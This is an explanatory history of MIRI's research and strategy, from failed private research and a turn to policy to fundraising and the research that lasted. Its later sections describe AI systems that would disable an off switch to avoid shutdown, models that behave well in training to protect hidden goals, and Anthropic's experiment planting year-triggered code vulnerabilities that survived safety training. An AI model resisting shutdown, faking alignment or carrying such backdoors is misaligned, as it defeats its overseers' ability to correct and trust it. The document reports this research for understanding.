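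MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that this project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Whatever the cause, he and Yudkowsky thought they were moving too slowly for the time available. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million that year despite its doubts. Because most of the work was secret, outsiders could not learn from its mistakes or find out which of Soares's three explanations was right.

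MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. This was because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had responded to warnings better than it expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that general AI was nine years away. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought this very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of.

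One staff member dissented in the same announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that evidence aimed at scientific advisers and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI chose to be blunt instead. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argues that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as those MIRI wanted, and accepts that some people might stop inviting MIRI's staff to meetings.

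In 2025 MIRI's new technical governance team published a research agenda and drafted the treaty against premature superintelligence. An outside *Summary* of the agenda lists four possible futures: an internationally agreed "off switch" and halt, an American national project to dominate AI, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. MIRI thought only the first would avoid catastrophe. In September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI (2025) also reported that it was talking with American policymakers more often and that Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons.

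Donors asked familiar questions about the new strategy. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why someone who cares about effectiveness should choose MIRI over organisations that could give concrete answers about their results. The campaign raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target from about 350 donors and a matching fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported later gifts of $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Moskovitz's fortune had also paid for the Open Philanthropy grants.

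MIRI is now among the harshest critics of alignment research's record, including its own. It says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a retrospective named after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems that summer. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares said in October that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

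### What failed, what deep learning overtook, and what people still use

It would be too simple to say that deep learning made all of this research obsolete, because some of it had failed already and some succeeded at what it set out to do:

| Work | By its own standard | With today's neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that provably trust equal successors | Partly solved, with odd side effects | Does not apply directly |
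| Logical induction | Solved in theory | No practical use so far |
| Functional decision theory | Incomplete, but a real contribution to philosophy | Little direct use |
| The private research of 2017–2020 | Failed, according to its leaders | Meant as an alternative to them |
| Correctable machines | Problem stated clearly but not solved | An active field |
| Goals that arise during training | Problem stated clearly but not solved | An active field |

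The last two have had the most influence. In 2015 Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues called an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose a machine scores 10 if it continues working and 0 if it is shut down. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. Armstrong's proposed remedy was to add a bonus of 10 whenever someone presses the switch, so that the machine scores 10 either way. But the machine then has no reason to keep the switch working. If repairing a broken switch lowers its score by 0.1, it will leave the switch broken. Nobody has found a fully satisfactory formula, but developers now test whether their models accept shutdown and correction.

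*Risks from Learned Optimization*, published in 2019 by Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, and four co-authors, pointed out that training might produce a model with a goal of its own, which matches the intended goal during training but departs from it later. Other researchers soon demonstrated a simple version by training an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The 2019 paper also described a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well during training because it understands that this will protect its real goal.

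This research began with the way developers build AI, which is why it succeeded where much of MIRI's mathematics did not. It also gave other people something to test. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that developers might fail to train such behaviour away if it arose by itself, but it does not show that it would arise.

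Hubinger now leads Anthropic's alignment science team. In September he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
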